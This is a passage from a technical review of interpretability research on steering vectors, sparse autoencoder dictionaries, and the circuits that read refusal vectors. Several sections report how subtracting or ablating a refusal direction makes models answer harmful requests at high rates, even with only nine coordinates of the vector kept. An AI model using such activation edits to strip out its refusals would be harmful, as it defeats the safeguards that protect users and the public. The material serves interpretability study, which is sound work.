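The full circuits are much larger than the part described here. When only the circuit's nodes were active in the layers studied, about 500 nodes were needed to reach an average faithfulness of 0.6, which still left out 40% of the effect. When the researchers tested only layers 11 and 12 and left the other layers intact, 10 to 60 nodes were enough for the same score. These smaller circuits are easier to interpret, but they explain only one step of the computation, because the other layers still run normally.

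Removing features from the full model gave a similar result. Marks and colleagues had needed to disable only tens of features to damage performance, while Kharlapenko and colleagues needed to disable several hundred. When Kharlapenko and colleagues disabled the most important nodes for one task until its faithfulness dropped to 0.3, most other tasks were largely unaffected. The exceptions were closely related tasks, such as different translation tasks, or naming the language of a person and the language of a place.

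### Did cleaning find the features that the task vector uses?

After the first step, the cleaning process no longer refers to the original task vector. It rewards any combination of features that improves the answers, and optimisation can improve them well beyond what the original vector achieves. In *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025) trained task vectors directly on prediction loss, without a dictionary. At the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, ordinary task vectors gave an average accuracy of 37.8% over seven datasets, while trained vectors gave 83.5%, slightly more than few-shot prompts. The trained vectors also worked at a position where the ordinary ones failed. When added at the fourth token instead of the last, they still reached 78.4%, while the ordinary ones dropped to 2.2%.

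One way to do this is to favour the right set of answer words. Yang and colleagues found that a vector trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 46% on a similar task with the same labels, "true" and "false", and almost nothing on tasks with other labels. This shortcut is less useful for most of the tasks used in cleaning, because every antonym or translation is a different word. But a feature that favours capital cities in general would still lower the loss for naming a country's capital, without representing the relation between the country and its capital.

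Better performance after cleaning is also weak evidence that the remaining features are the important ones. Suppose a task vector has three features that change the score for the right answer by +3, +1 and −2, for a total effect of 2. Dropping the third feature raises the total to 4, although the effects of the other two are unchanged. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves a general version of this for a related method that copies part of an activation from one run into another. For small changes, the effects of parts at right angles add up to the effect of the whole, so a part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect.

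They then showed that the size of the effect depends strongly on the training objective. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible had three times the effect of copying the entire activation just before the output. Training it to match the effect of the full copy, with everything else the same, removed most of the excess. They found this across fourteen models. Cleaning chooses SAE coefficients instead of a direction to copy, so the size of the problem may differ, but its objective has the same weakness because it rewards the lowest possible loss. A comparable fix would be to reward coefficients for reproducing the original vector's loss. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report trying this.

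An optimised vector might also work through a route that is normally inactive in the model. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this can happen when researchers copy a single direction between runs. The misleading direction combines two parts in equal amounts: one that differs between the runs but has no effect on the output, and one that could affect the output but normally stays constant. Copying the combined direction uses the difference in the first part to change the second. Tanyel and Ayvaz note that other researchers dispute whether the original example shows this. Cleaning offers some protection because it can only use features that the encoder found in an average of real activations, but it doesn't limit how strong those features can become.

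The detection features are the clearest evidence that cleaning doesn't always explain how the original vector steers. To find these features with cleaning, the researchers collected vectors from output tokens and added them to the "Y" of a made-up example, "X → Y", placed before the real question. The original vectors usually didn't steer the model, but the cleaned ones often did. When only the cleaned vector worked, cleaning had found features that are present in the original vector and would work if they were stronger.

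Still, several results suggest that cleaning finds features the model uses. The best evidence is that both types of feature had large estimated effects in the circuits, which came from few-shot prompts without steering. Those estimates didn't involve cleaning, although they relied on the same dictionaries. The link between detection and execution features also shows that something in the model normally activates the execution features, so they aren't unused directions that happen to produce the right output.

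An experiment on Phi-3 Mini supports the same conclusion. Cleaned vectors worked at much earlier layers than the originals, which could mean that the optimiser had found an artificial route. The researchers added a cleaned vector at layer 4 and examined the resulting activations at layer 18. These shared many features with an ordinary layer 18 task vector, with more weight on those related to the task, so the early vector seems to have triggered the model's usual representation of the task. Cheng and colleagues similarly found that refusal vectors from different methods can act through the same later parts of the model.

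Even a perfect account of a task vector might not describe how the model does the task by itself. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, tested this with *function vectors*, task vectors built from the outputs of selected attention heads. They used verb tenses in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. They started with few-shot prompts with shuffled answers, then replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correctly ordered prompt. The model chose the right answer every time when they did this at the chosen layer and every later one, but replacing the activation only at the chosen layer had less than 2% of that effect.

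Adding the function vector at the same layer had 54% of the effect in Qwen and 82% in Llama. But these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the natural difference between the two prompts. When Shih and colleagues shrank them to that length, their effect also fell below 2%. They tested only one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there. The mismatch is probably smaller for ordinary task vectors, because cleaning starts from them at their original length. It would help to compare the coefficients after cleaning, and the strength of 15 used for single features, with those features' usual activations at an arrow.

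Cleaning also may not always produce the same list. Venkatesh and Kurapath call for another constraint because behaviour alone can't identify a unique steering vector. Requiring a small number of SAE features is such a constraint, but several short lists could give almost the same loss. Kharlapenko and colleagues often saw multiple execution and detection features competing for the same task. In the Phi-3 experiments, some dense features also remained after cleaning, and removing them noticeably hurt performance, so the features with sensible labels didn't account for all of it.

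A more direct test would be to delete the cleaned features from the original task vector and steer with what is left. If the remainder no longer worked, the original vector must have depended on those features. If it still worked, cleaning would have found only one of several ways to produce the same answer. Kharlapenko and colleagues don't report this test. Their experiments are good evidence that execution features are part of how the model learns from examples, but weaker evidence that a cleaned list accounts for everything the original vector does.

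## Does a dictionary built for differences work better?

All the methods so far use an existing dictionary. But an ordinary SAE learns its dictionary from single activations, and its coefficients can't be negative, so they can't show that a vector points away from a feature. Some researchers have allowed negative coefficients, which makes dictionaries more compact, but the two main designs haven't been tried on steering vectors. Others have trained dictionaries on differences between activations. These reconstruct a steering vector closely from very few directions, but each covers only the dataset it was trained on.

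### Letting coefficients be negative

*AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025) changes one step of the common TopK SAE design. A TopK encoder scores every feature, keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero. AbsTopK keeps the $k$ scores with the largest absolute value, along with their signs. With $k = 2$ and scores of 3, 1, −4 and 0.5, TopK keeps 3 and 1, while AbsTopK keeps −4 and 3.

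Zhu and colleagues argue that ordinary SAEs split concepts with two opposite ends into separate features. They show an AbsTopK feature that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences. An ordinary SAE would need two features for this. Across four models, AbsTopK usually reconstructed activations more accurately than TopK with the same number of active features. It also did best on a benchmark that tests whether deleting a few features stops a classifier from relying on a misleading clue, such as a person's gender when predicting their profession. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, AbsTopK scored 0.27, compared with 0.20 for TopK and 0.22 for JumpReLU.

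Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues (2026), in *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, left that benchmark out of their own tests because a 2026 audit had questioned its reliability. Their SAE doesn't fix the number of active features. It learns a threshold on each side of zero for every feature, $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$, and compares them with a score $\pi$:

- If $\pi > \delta^+$, the feature is active with a positive coefficient.
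- If $\pi < -\delta^-$, it is active with a negative coefficient.
- Otherwise, its coefficient is zero.

*Gated* SAEs decide which features are active in one step and calculate their coefficients in another, so the penalty that keeps most features inactive doesn't also shrink the coefficients of the active ones.

Wieciech and colleagues compared a sign-aware SAE with 16,384 features to an ordinary gated SAE with 32,768 on Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, with about 64 features active at a time. The sign-aware SAE explained nearly as much of the variance or slightly more, and its share of dead features was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. In the residual stream, where steering vectors are added, the variance explained differed by about 0.001 or less, so the benefit there was a smaller dictionary with fewer dead features.

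### Can two features do the same job?

An SAE without negative coefficients can still represent a line with two ends by storing two opposite features, as the dense pairs in Gemma Scope show. Wieciech and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data built from quantities that could be positive or negative. An ordinary gated SAE with 256 features reconstructed the data as well as a sign-aware one with 128. Excluding negative coefficients therefore requires more features but doesn't prevent accurate reconstruction.

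This reply is weaker for steering vectors, because an ordinary activation may never contain a negative amount of a feature such as objecting, so training would not lead an SAE to learn the opposite feature. A signed dictionary could represent a decrease in objecting with a negative coefficient, such as −2, on the objecting feature.

Such a coefficient may be hard to interpret. Wieciech and colleagues took 150 sign-aware features that were active in both directions and showed two language models the texts that activated each side, without labels. Of the 135 features with an agreed verdict, only two had sides with clearly opposite meanings. One of these separated concrete, countable plural nouns from abstract ones. For 64% of the features, the two sides were unrelated. The rate was similar for sides taken at random from different features (65%) and for AbsTopK features (59%). The models agreed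 only moderately, and often one or both could not interpret a side. Still, the "man" and "woman" feature is probably unusual.

Suppose a feature is positive on objections and negative on recipes. A corrigibility vector's coefficient of −2 on this feature could then mean either less objecting or more recipe content. Finding out which requires checking the feature's coefficients on the original prompts.

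The two directions of a sign-aware feature had opposite effects on the model, even when their names were not opposites. Wieciech and colleagues set each feature to a strongly positive and then a strongly negative value, and compared how the next-token predictions changed. On a scale where 1 means exactly opposite changes, sign-aware features averaged 0.83. Pairs of nearly opposite features in an ordinary gated SAE averaged between −0.38 and −0.71, so the two features tended to change the predictions in the same way. Random directions also had negative scores, because pushing either way along them mostly damaged the output. A signed feature therefore seems to give better control over the model than a pair of nearly opposite features.

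Neither group decomposed a steering vector. Zhu and colleagues used the ordinary mean difference only as another steering method to compare with AbsTopK. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, mean-difference steering made the model safer than AbsTopK steering did in three of four settings and less safe in the fourth, never by more than one percentage point. AbsTopK steering did at least as well on MMLU in all four.

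These SAEs may also not work on a steering vector directly. Both were trained on ordinary activations, and the sign-aware encoder subtracts a constant vector from its input, so it would probably decompose a short steering vector incorrectly, much as Gemma Scope's encoder does. Encoding the positive and negative prompts separately would avoid this problem, but an ordinary SAE also gives negative differences that way, so a signed dictionary would add less.

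### Learning from pairs of texts

Training the dictionary on differences avoids the problem of the missing default component, because no training example contains that component. Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025) described an early version in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*. They subtract the activation for one text from the activation for another and train an SAE on the result. The encoder is a linear map plus a constant, so coefficients can be negative. A limit on their average total size pushes most of them towards zero.

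The two texts in a pair may differ in several unknown ways. In one example, both describe a round frame, but one frame is pretty, pink and matte and the other is ugly, grey and metallic. Of the five concepts, only beauty, colour and finish change, so only those three need to appear in the decomposition. From many such pairs, the SAE can learn which changes belong together.

Joshi and colleagues proved that the best solution recovers the individual concepts, apart from their order and scale, if certain conditions hold. The main ones are:

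- The model represents each concept as a direction in its activations.
- The directions of the concepts that vary are linearly independent, so there can't be more of them than the stream has dimensions.
- For any two of these concepts, some pairs of texts change the first and leave the second alone.

The third condition is needed because two concepts that always change together look like one. The proof also assumes that the researcher knows how many concepts vary, which is unrealistic for ordinary text.

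Joshi and colleagues measured how closely the learned features matched known labels, with 1 as a perfect match. On simple word pairs with two correlated concepts, their SAE scored 0.90 and Gemma Scope scored 0.58. The advantage was smaller on behaviours. Their SAE scored 0.71 to Gemma Scope's 0.63 on sycophancy, and 0.62 to 0.61 on refusal, where the margin of error was 0.04. A simple classifier trained on the labels scored 1.00 on sycophancy and 0.90 on refusal. The guarantee seems to help most on data built to meet its conditions, and Joshi and colleagues don't claim that their method is better in general.

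Their main experiments also used the model's final layer. No later heads or layers can respond to a vector added there, so the results provide little evidence about steering in the middle of a model.

### Dissecting a steering vector

In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu and colleagues used the same idea to take apart an existing vector. They tested their method, Steering Vector Dissection, at a middle and a later layer of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They built one vector by subtracting the average activations on general replies from those on answers to biomedical questions, and another by subtracting the average activations on safe replies from those on unsafe ones. Each of the four sets contained 8,192 prompts with replies.

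The method has five steps:

1. Record the activation at every token of the replies.
2. Match each positive activation with its nearest negative one, measured by cosine similarity within a batch, and subtract.
3. Train an SAE with 16 features on these differences, with about four active at a time.
4. Steer the model with each feature separately and have a language model describe how the replies change.
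5. Discard features that are irrelevant to the dataset, poorly described or duplicates.

The matching matters because these replies don't come in ready-made pairs. An activation contains, roughly, information about the current word and its context. Subtracting the activation on "the" from the activation on "tumour" would mostly give the difference between the two words. Nearest neighbours tend to be activations on the same or similar words, so subtracting one from the other leaves mostly the difference in context. But the nearest negative activation may also have the most similar context, and subtracting it then removes some of the difference the researchers want to study.

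The SAE has no decoder bias, and the researchers don't centre the data before training, so the features have to account for the whole steering vector. The average of the differences is close to that vector, so a decoder bias could store most of it and leave the features to describe only variations around it.

The coefficients still can't be negative, but this does less harm than in an ordinary SAE. If unsafe replies contain less of a concept with direction $d$, the difference contains some amount of $-d$. Because the SAE is trained on many such differences, it can learn $-d$ as a separate feature and give it a positive coefficient. The subtraction also always runs in the same order, so most concepts should change mainly in one direction. A concept that rises in some pairs and falls in others would need two of the 16 features. This dictionary would probably fail to describe a reversed steering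 vector.

To test the dictionary, Hiramatsu and colleagues put the plain mean difference into the encoder, after lengthening it because averaging had made it much shorter than the individual differences. Lengthening wouldn't be enough for an ordinary SAE, because its encoder expects a default component, but this SAE was trained without one. The rebuilt vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the originals. Vectors rebuilt from sixteen random directions would typically reach less than 0.1 in models of this size, so the match is informative, although the dictionary had been trained on the same kind of data. A similarity of 0.96 leaves out about 8% of the squared length, and the researchers didn't report whether the rebuilt vectors steer as well as the originals.

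The decomposition was also less sparse than expected from training. Between 9 and 14 of the 16 features were active for each mean vector, presumably because it averages many differences that each use a different set of four features.

### Are the features more specific than the vector?

A steering vector should have more varied effects across prompts if it mixes several concepts than if it represents only one. To measure this variation, Hiramatsu and colleagues steered the model on 128 general instructions and had a language model name the main concept that steering introduced for each. They converted these names into text embeddings, which are vectors that represent meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs.

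The table compares the plain mean difference with the SAE's features and two controls. Numbers in brackets show how many directions survived the filtering.

| Data | Model and layer | Plain vector | SAE features | Random differences | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 (4) | 0.209 (3) | 0.396 (4) |
| Biomedical | Qwen, 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 (4) | 0.187 (2) | 0.452 (3) |
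| Biomedical | Llama, 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 (2) | 0.249 (1) | 0.554 (5) |
| Biomedical | Llama, 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 (4) | 0.389 (2) | 0.325 (1) |
| Safety | Qwen, 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 (7) | 0.549 (2) | 0.384 (7) |
| Safety | Qwen, 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 (5) | 0.230 (1) | 0.446 (4) |
| Safety | Llama, 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 (6) | 0.276 (2) | 0.373 (4) |
| Safety | Llama, 23 | 0.155 | 0.291 (4) | none | 0.385 (1) |

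The SAE's features were more consistent than the plain vector in seven of eight cases. At layer 20 of Qwen, the biomedical vector split into four features: cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. Steering with the whole vector introduced a much wider range of concepts, from mouse models and immune responses to supply chains and the difficulty of a Sudoku.

The exception was the safety vector at layer 13 of Qwen, where the plain vector scored 0.504 and the features averaged 0.438. Hiramatsu and colleagues explain that this vector mostly made the model talk about cyberattacks, so its effect was already narrow. When they repeated the experiment with a different random seed, the plain vector scored 0.505 and the features 0.574, so the exception may be specific to one SAE. It also shows a weakness of the measure, which gives a high score to a vector that does one thing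 repeatedly, even if the vector contains other components that rarely show in the text.

Filtering explains part of the advantage. One test kept a feature only if its description matched its effect on new prompts, which favours consistent features. Hiramatsu and colleagues therefore put 16 randomly chosen differences through the same filter in each setting. Those that passed beat the plain vector in five of the seven settings where any passed. The SAE's features beat the random differences in six of those seven, and more of them passed the filter, 36 compared with 13. So the SAE did find better directions, but the first comparison overstates how much better they are.

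The other control was *singular value decomposition* (SVD), a standard way to find perpendicular directions that account for most of a dataset. It needs no training and isn't sparse. Its directions scored higher than the SAE's in five of the eight cases, although in one of those five only one direction survived. SVD also started with 32 candidates, because each of its 16 directions could point either way.

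The SAE adds a different set of concepts. On the safety data, its features tended to represent kinds of harmful content, while many SVD directions represented precautions or legal compliance. At layer 23 of Llama, the one surviving SVD direction made the model use the word "online", whereas the SAE's four features included ones for hacking and emotional manipulation. A larger SAE also gave finer concepts. As the dictionary grew from 16 to 128 features in one setting, the number of surviving features rose from 7 to 33 and their average consistency rose from 0.438 to 0.559. SVD gained only a few directions and became slightly less consistent.

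The best evidence that the features matter comes from the safety data. The "unsafe" vector contained refusal components that partly cancelled its effect. This would be hard to guess from how the vector was made, and a decomposition should catch this kind of confound.

### What a separate dictionary costs

Each of the eight settings had a dictionary of 16 features, and only 36 of the 128 features received a usable name. The rest were irrelevant, poorly described or redundant. Every mean vector used at least nine features, but no setting had more than seven with usable names, so part of each vector remained unexplained even though the reconstruction was accurate.

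The feature names may also be unreliable. Hiramatsu and colleagues had one language model describe the features and a smaller one score the descriptions and name the concepts for the consistency measure. They had no human labels for comparison and didn't measure whether different judges agreed. They also steered very strongly, adding a vector 80% to 100% as long as an average activation. A feature's name therefore describes what happens when someone adds a lot of it, which may differ from what it represents at its natural strength in the steering vector. The consistency measure may also underrate features that mainly suppress something, because it looks for a concept that steering introduced.

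The number of concepts in a vector depends on the size of the dictionary, which the researcher chooses. With 16 features, hacking might be one concept, while a larger dictionary separates malware, software flaws and attacks on websites. Changing the random seed gave broadly similar themes but different numbers of features. Hiramatsu and colleagues don't claim that any one decomposition is correct.

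A dictionary of this kind also needs thousands of examples, while a few hundred pairs are enough for a contrastive vector. And because each dataset gets its own dictionary, different datasets don't share a common set of features. Gemma Scope provides one, so anyone can look up the same feature in a refusal vector and a sycophancy vector, or read the ordinary texts that activate it. To tell whether two vectors share a component using separate dictionaries, one would have to compare the directions themselves, because the language model might describe matching directions differently.

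## Which attention heads and layers read a steering vector?

In April 2026, Cheng and colleagues looked for the components that read refusal vectors in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They found that about a tenth of the connections in the later layers account for most of the vectors' effect. The vectors change what attention heads copy, and their influence on which tokens the heads attend to matters little.

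### Two runs on the same text

The main vector was the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. In Gemma 2 2B, adding it at every token position raised the refusal rate on harmless requests from 1% to 100%. Subtracting it raised the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer from 0% to 80%.

Attribution patching usually compares runs on two different prompts. Cheng and colleagues instead ran the model twice on the same text, once with a steering vector and once without, so every difference between the runs comes from steering. They then scored the connections from each *node* to the nodes after it. The nodes are the steering vector, the attention heads, the MLP layers and the output layer, which scores possible next tokens. Connections to a head's query, key and value inputs are scored separately.

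The score of the connection from node $p$ to node $q$ is

$$\big(o_p^{\text{steered}} - o_p^{\text{unsteered}}\big) \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{t=1}^{10} g_q(\alpha_t).$$

Here $o_p$ is what node $p$ writes to the stream. The gradient $g_q(\alpha_t)$ measures how much the model's preference for the steered response changes with the input to $q$, at steering strength $\alpha_t$. The ten strengths run from near zero to full strength.

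Using several strengths helps when a node has a threshold. Suppose full strength is 1, and a neuron's output stays at zero until the strength reaches 0.5, then rises in step with it to 0.5. The gradient at zero strength predicts no change in output, and the gradient at full strength predicts a change of 1. Averaging the gradient over the ten strengths predicts the actual change of 0.5.

A refusal takes many tokens, so the researchers scored each token of the response separately. Suppose the unsteered model would begin with "I" and the steered model with "Here". The preference at that position is the output score of "Here" minus the output score of "I". Both runs then receive "Here" as the next token, and the researchers compare their next predictions. If both now predict "is", the preference is zero, so they skip that position. They did the same with the unsteered model's replies, on harmful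 and harmless requests, and averaged the scores over all the positions they kept, about 40,000 for Gemma.

### How much of the model carries the effect?

To build a circuit, Cheng and colleagues kept the connections with the highest scores and dropped any that didn't lie on a path from the vector to the output. They then steered the model while holding all other connections at their unsteered values. They looked for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.85:

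| Model | Connections after the steering layer | Connections in the circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 8,790 | 900 | 10% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 124,441 | 13,500 | 11% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 195,865 | 16,100 | 8% |

The connections outside a circuit had almost no effect on their own, whatever the circuit's size, so the method probably did not miss a second route that could produce the behaviour by itself.

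These circuits are a small share of the model, but 13,500 connections are too many to read one by one. Most of them don't start at the steering vector. Of the 100 strongest connections in Gemma, 24 come directly from the vector, and the rest carry its effects between later nodes. In the larger models, 10% or less of the strongest connections start at the vector.

Faithfulness here measures preferences between pairs of tokens in a fixed text, so a circuit could score 0.85 and still produce a somewhat different reply if the model wrote freely. The researchers found and tested the circuits on the same requests, which may inflate the scores slightly. However, circuits found from only one of the four kinds of text were also largely faithful, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of replies.

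### Different vectors, nearly the same circuit

Cheng and colleagues also trained two refusal vectors each for Gemma and Llama, at the same layers as the originals. One was trained to make the desired responses more likely, and the other to make the model prefer the desired response to the undesired one. The three vectors for each model pointed in quite different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.10 and 0.42. Yet about 90% or more of the connections in a smaller circuit for one vector also appeared in a larger circuit for another.

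Circuits that overlap heavily could still differ in a few important connections, so they also swapped circuits between vectors. Each vector kept most of its effect when only another vector's circuit could carry it. Randomly chosen circuits twice the size preserved less than 10% of the effect.

This is good evidence that vectors with different contents can work through the same readers, though the way the two new vectors were trained makes it less surprising. Models seldom answer harmful requests by themselves, so the example answers came from a model steered with the original vector. Training on those answers pushed the new vectors toward reproducing the original's effect. Vectors built from independent examples would be a stricter test, as would vectors added at different layers.

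### Where the strongest connections lead

The next table compares the strongest connections with all possible connections by the input they lead to. Queries and keys determine which positions a head attends to, and values determine what it copies from them.

| Destination | Gemma: all | Gemma: top 100 | Llama: all | Llama: top 1,000 | Qwen: all | Qwen: top 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys | 69% | 0% | 78% | 7.5% | 81% | 5.8% |
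| Values | 23% | 16% | 19% | 31.9% | 16% | 24.0% |
| MLP layers | 7% | 50% | 3% | 52.8% | 2% | 56.0% |
| Output layer | 1% | 34% | 0.3% | 7.8% | 0.3% | 14.2% |

Most possible connections lead to queries and keys, but few of the strongest ones do. The strongest connections lead to MLP layers far more often than anywhere else, even though MLP layers have few inputs. In Gemma, about a third of the strongest connections lead straight to the output layer. These counts don't measure how much each connection contributes, so they don't establish that MLPs matter more than attention.

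### What a head copies from the vector

An attention head's direct response to a steering vector is simple enough to work out exactly. Before the stream reaches the head, the model rescales it. It divides the vector at each position by its root-mean-square size (RMS), then multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. Let $\gamma$ be the list of these weights, and let $\odot$ mean multiplying two lists coordinate by coordinate. If the stream at position $j$ is $x_j$ and the steering vector is $v$, both written as rows, the head receives

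$$\frac{(x_j + \alpha v) \odot \gamma}{\text{RMS}(x_j + \alpha v)} = c_j\,(x_j \odot \gamma) + \alpha c_j\,(v \odot \gamma), \qquad c_j = \frac{1}{\text{RMS}(x_j + \alpha v)} .$$

The head multiplies this by its OV matrix $W_{OV}$ and adds up the results from all positions, using the attention weights $A_{ij}$. Its output at position $i$ is therefore

$$\sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j\,(x_j \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV} \;+\; \alpha\Big(\sum_j A_{ij}\,c_j\Big)\,(v \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV} .$$

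The first part is what the head copies from the stream itself. The second part comes directly from steering, and its direction is what Cheng and colleagues call the *steering value vector*:

$$\text{svv}(v) = (v \odot \gamma)\,W_{OV} .$$

Nothing in this expression depends on the prompt, because $v$ is fixed and training has already set $\gamma$ and $W_{OV}$. The text affects only the number in the large brackets. That number is always positive, so the text can make the head's contribution longer or shorter but can't change its direction. (Gemma 2 rescales the head's output a second time, which multiplies the steering value vector by another fixed list of weights.)

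The formula also suggests why attention patterns might matter little. A head's attention weights add up to 1, and steering adds the same vector at every position. If the $c_j$ are similar, the head copies about the same amount of $v$ whichever positions it attends to. This would not hold if researchers added the vector at only a few positions, because the head would then have to attend to those positions to copy it.

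### The words nearest to each head's contribution

The tokens nearest to the Gemma refusal vector trained to make the desired responses more likely are gibberish, including "disambiguazione" and "httphttps". The steering value vectors of some heads are much easier to interpret. For head 1 in layer 16, about half of the twenty nearest tokens are forms or fragments of "prohibit" and "forbid", including a Chinese character with that meaning. The same head gives similar words for all three of Gemma's refusal vectors. In Llama, the original vector's nearest tokens include "istan" and "Raymond", but the nearest tokens to one head's steering value vector include "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot".

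The complete lists are less coherent than the words selected for the main figure. For one Gemma head, the figure shows "never", "ephemeral" and "malignant", but the full list also contains "ciudad", "seille" and "jButton". The method also adds little for Qwen, where the vector's own nearest tokens already include "illegal" and "unethical".

Cheng and colleagues don't report passing random vectors through the same heads, which would be a useful control. Each head can write only to a small subspace, so a head specialised in prohibition might give words like "forbid" for many inputs. These heads' high scores show that they contribute to steering, but the word lists are weaker evidence of what they contribute.

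### Heads that work against the effect

Head 6 in layer 17 of Gemma has a strongly negative score, so its response to the vector reduces the steering effect. The words nearest its steering value vector are incoherent, but those nearest the reversed vector are related to harm. The head therefore seems to remove the concept that other heads add. In layer 22 of Qwen, head 4's contribution points towards words such as "forbidden" and "illegal", while head 6's points away from nearly the same words.

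Cheng and colleagues suggest this happens because a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions, so a vector that represents a concept well in some heads may represent its opposite in others. Or these heads may normally keep a concept from becoming too strong. One could test how much they matter by blocking only their response and seeing whether the same steering strength then has a larger effect.

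*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of individual attention heads that are more strongly present in examples of a concept, yet suppress the concept when added to those outputs. Finding that a head responds to a concept therefore doesn't establish whether the head promotes or suppresses it.

### Freezing one route at a time

Attribution scores are estimates, so Cheng and colleagues also blocked parts of the steering effect while the model wrote complete replies. They did this in four ways:

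- **Attention patterns:** at every token, they ran the model without steering, saved where each head looked, and used those patterns in the steered run.
- **Values:** they did the same with the values, so that each head copied what it would have copied without steering.
- **Direct effect on values:** they removed only the steering vector itself from the input to the values. Changes that earlier heads and MLPs had made in response to the vector could still get through.
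- **Direct effect on MLPs:** they subtracted the steering vector from the input to each MLP layer.

The table shows how well steering still worked for Gemma, Llama and Qwen, in that order. The last column is the average loss over both kinds of request and all three models.

| What they blocked | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests refused | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80%, 85%, 83% | 100%, 97%, 98% | – |
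| Attention patterns | 74%, 70%, 70% | 97%, 86%, 93% | 8.83 |
| Values | 6%, 25%, 33% | 43%, 1%, 51% | 64.00 |
| Direct effect on values | 20%, 47%, 37% | 65%, 11%, 81% | 47.00 |
| Direct effect on MLPs | 57%, 9%, 50% | 71%, 47%, 38% | 45.17 |

The losses are in percentage points, although the paper gives them as percentages. Steering shifts the rates by about 89 points on average, so freezing the attention patterns removes about 10% of the effect and freezing the values removes about 70%.

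This is the strongest evidence that refusal steering depends little on where heads attend. The test froze every head's attention pattern at once, so it would have detected an effect spread over many heads. It doesn't rule out every influence on attention, because the saved patterns come from the text written so far, which already includes words that steering produced. If steering makes the model begin with "I cannot", heads can still attend to those words when processing later tokens.

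Blocking the direct effect on values causes a 47-point drop, compared with 64 points when the values are frozen. This suggests that much of the heads' contribution comes from copying the vector itself. However, these figures are averages, and the models differ greatly. On harmful requests, values matter most in Gemma, while the direct effect on MLPs matters most in Llama. With 100 requests of each kind, the gap between 47.00 and 45.17 is too small to show that one of these routes is more important.

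### Why the losses don't add up to 100%

The four losses add up to 165 points, more than the whole effect, partly because they overlap. Freezing the values also removes the vector's direct effect on them, so the 64-point loss already includes most or all of the 47-point loss.

Effects also pass from one component to another. A head in layer 16 changes the residual stream that an MLP in layer 17 receives, and the MLP may change what a later head copies. Blocking any step in this chain can stop the whole effect, so each step appears to account for all of it.

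Even when two routes are separate, their measured shares of the effect can add up to more or less than 100%, because each reply counts as either a refusal or an answer. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal score exceeds 5, and steering raises the score from 0 to 6, adding 3 through attention and 3 through MLPs. Blocking either route lowers the score to 3 and stops the refusal, so each route seems to carry 100% of the effect. If the threshold were 2, the model would still refuse with either route blocked, so each would seem to carry 0%. These experiments can show that a route is necessary, but not what share of the effect it carries.

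Cheng and colleagues blocked only the vector's direct effect on MLPs and didn't study what the MLPs do with it. Studying this would require looking at the features that become active inside the MLPs.

### Few coordinates or few features?

The same gradients show how sensitive the model's preference is to each coordinate of the stream at the steering layer. Cheng and colleagues set the vector's coordinates to zero where this sensitivity was low. They could zero about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the steering effect.

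Simpler ways of choosing which coordinates to remove also worked surprisingly well. Steering remained mostly effective after the researchers removed about 40% of the coordinates at random, or about the smallest 80%. Choosing by sensitivity matters more when removing more than that. In Llama, the original vector still made the model refuse 96.5% of harmless requests after the researchers removed 96.2% of its coordinates by sensitivity, compared with 34% when they removed the same number by size.

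In the most extreme result, the Llama vector had only 9 of its 3,072 coordinates left and still got harmful answers to 82.7% of requests on StrongREJECT, another set of harmful prompts, compared with 87.2% for the full vector. But the same nine coordinates were not enough to cause refusals, and made the model refuse only 4.5% of harmless requests.

A vector with few nonzero coordinates isn't necessarily made of few features. Suppose the stream has four coordinates and the dictionary contains the direction $(0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5,\ 0.5)$. A vector along this direction uses one feature but has four nonzero coordinates. The vector $(1,\ 0,\ 0,\ 0)$ has only one nonzero coordinate, but building it may take several features if none points in that direction. Removing 96% of a vector's coordinates leaves fewer numbers to examine, but it doesn't show what those numbers mean.

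Steering also harms Gemma's predictions of ordinary text more when 84% of the vector's coordinates are removed. *Perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts text, was 12.84 without steering, 17.63 with the full vector and 20.07 with the reduced one. If the removed coordinates had mostly been harmful noise, we would expect removing them to lower perplexity.

### The parts that write the refusal direction

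Besides components that read a refusal direction, an unsteered model needs components that produce one when it gets a harmful request. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) looked for the components that produce it in four models, including Gemma 2 2B. They calculated a refusal direction at one layer and removed it from the output of each earlier attention or MLP layer. They then looked for a smaller set of layers where removing it still made the model answer harmful requests.

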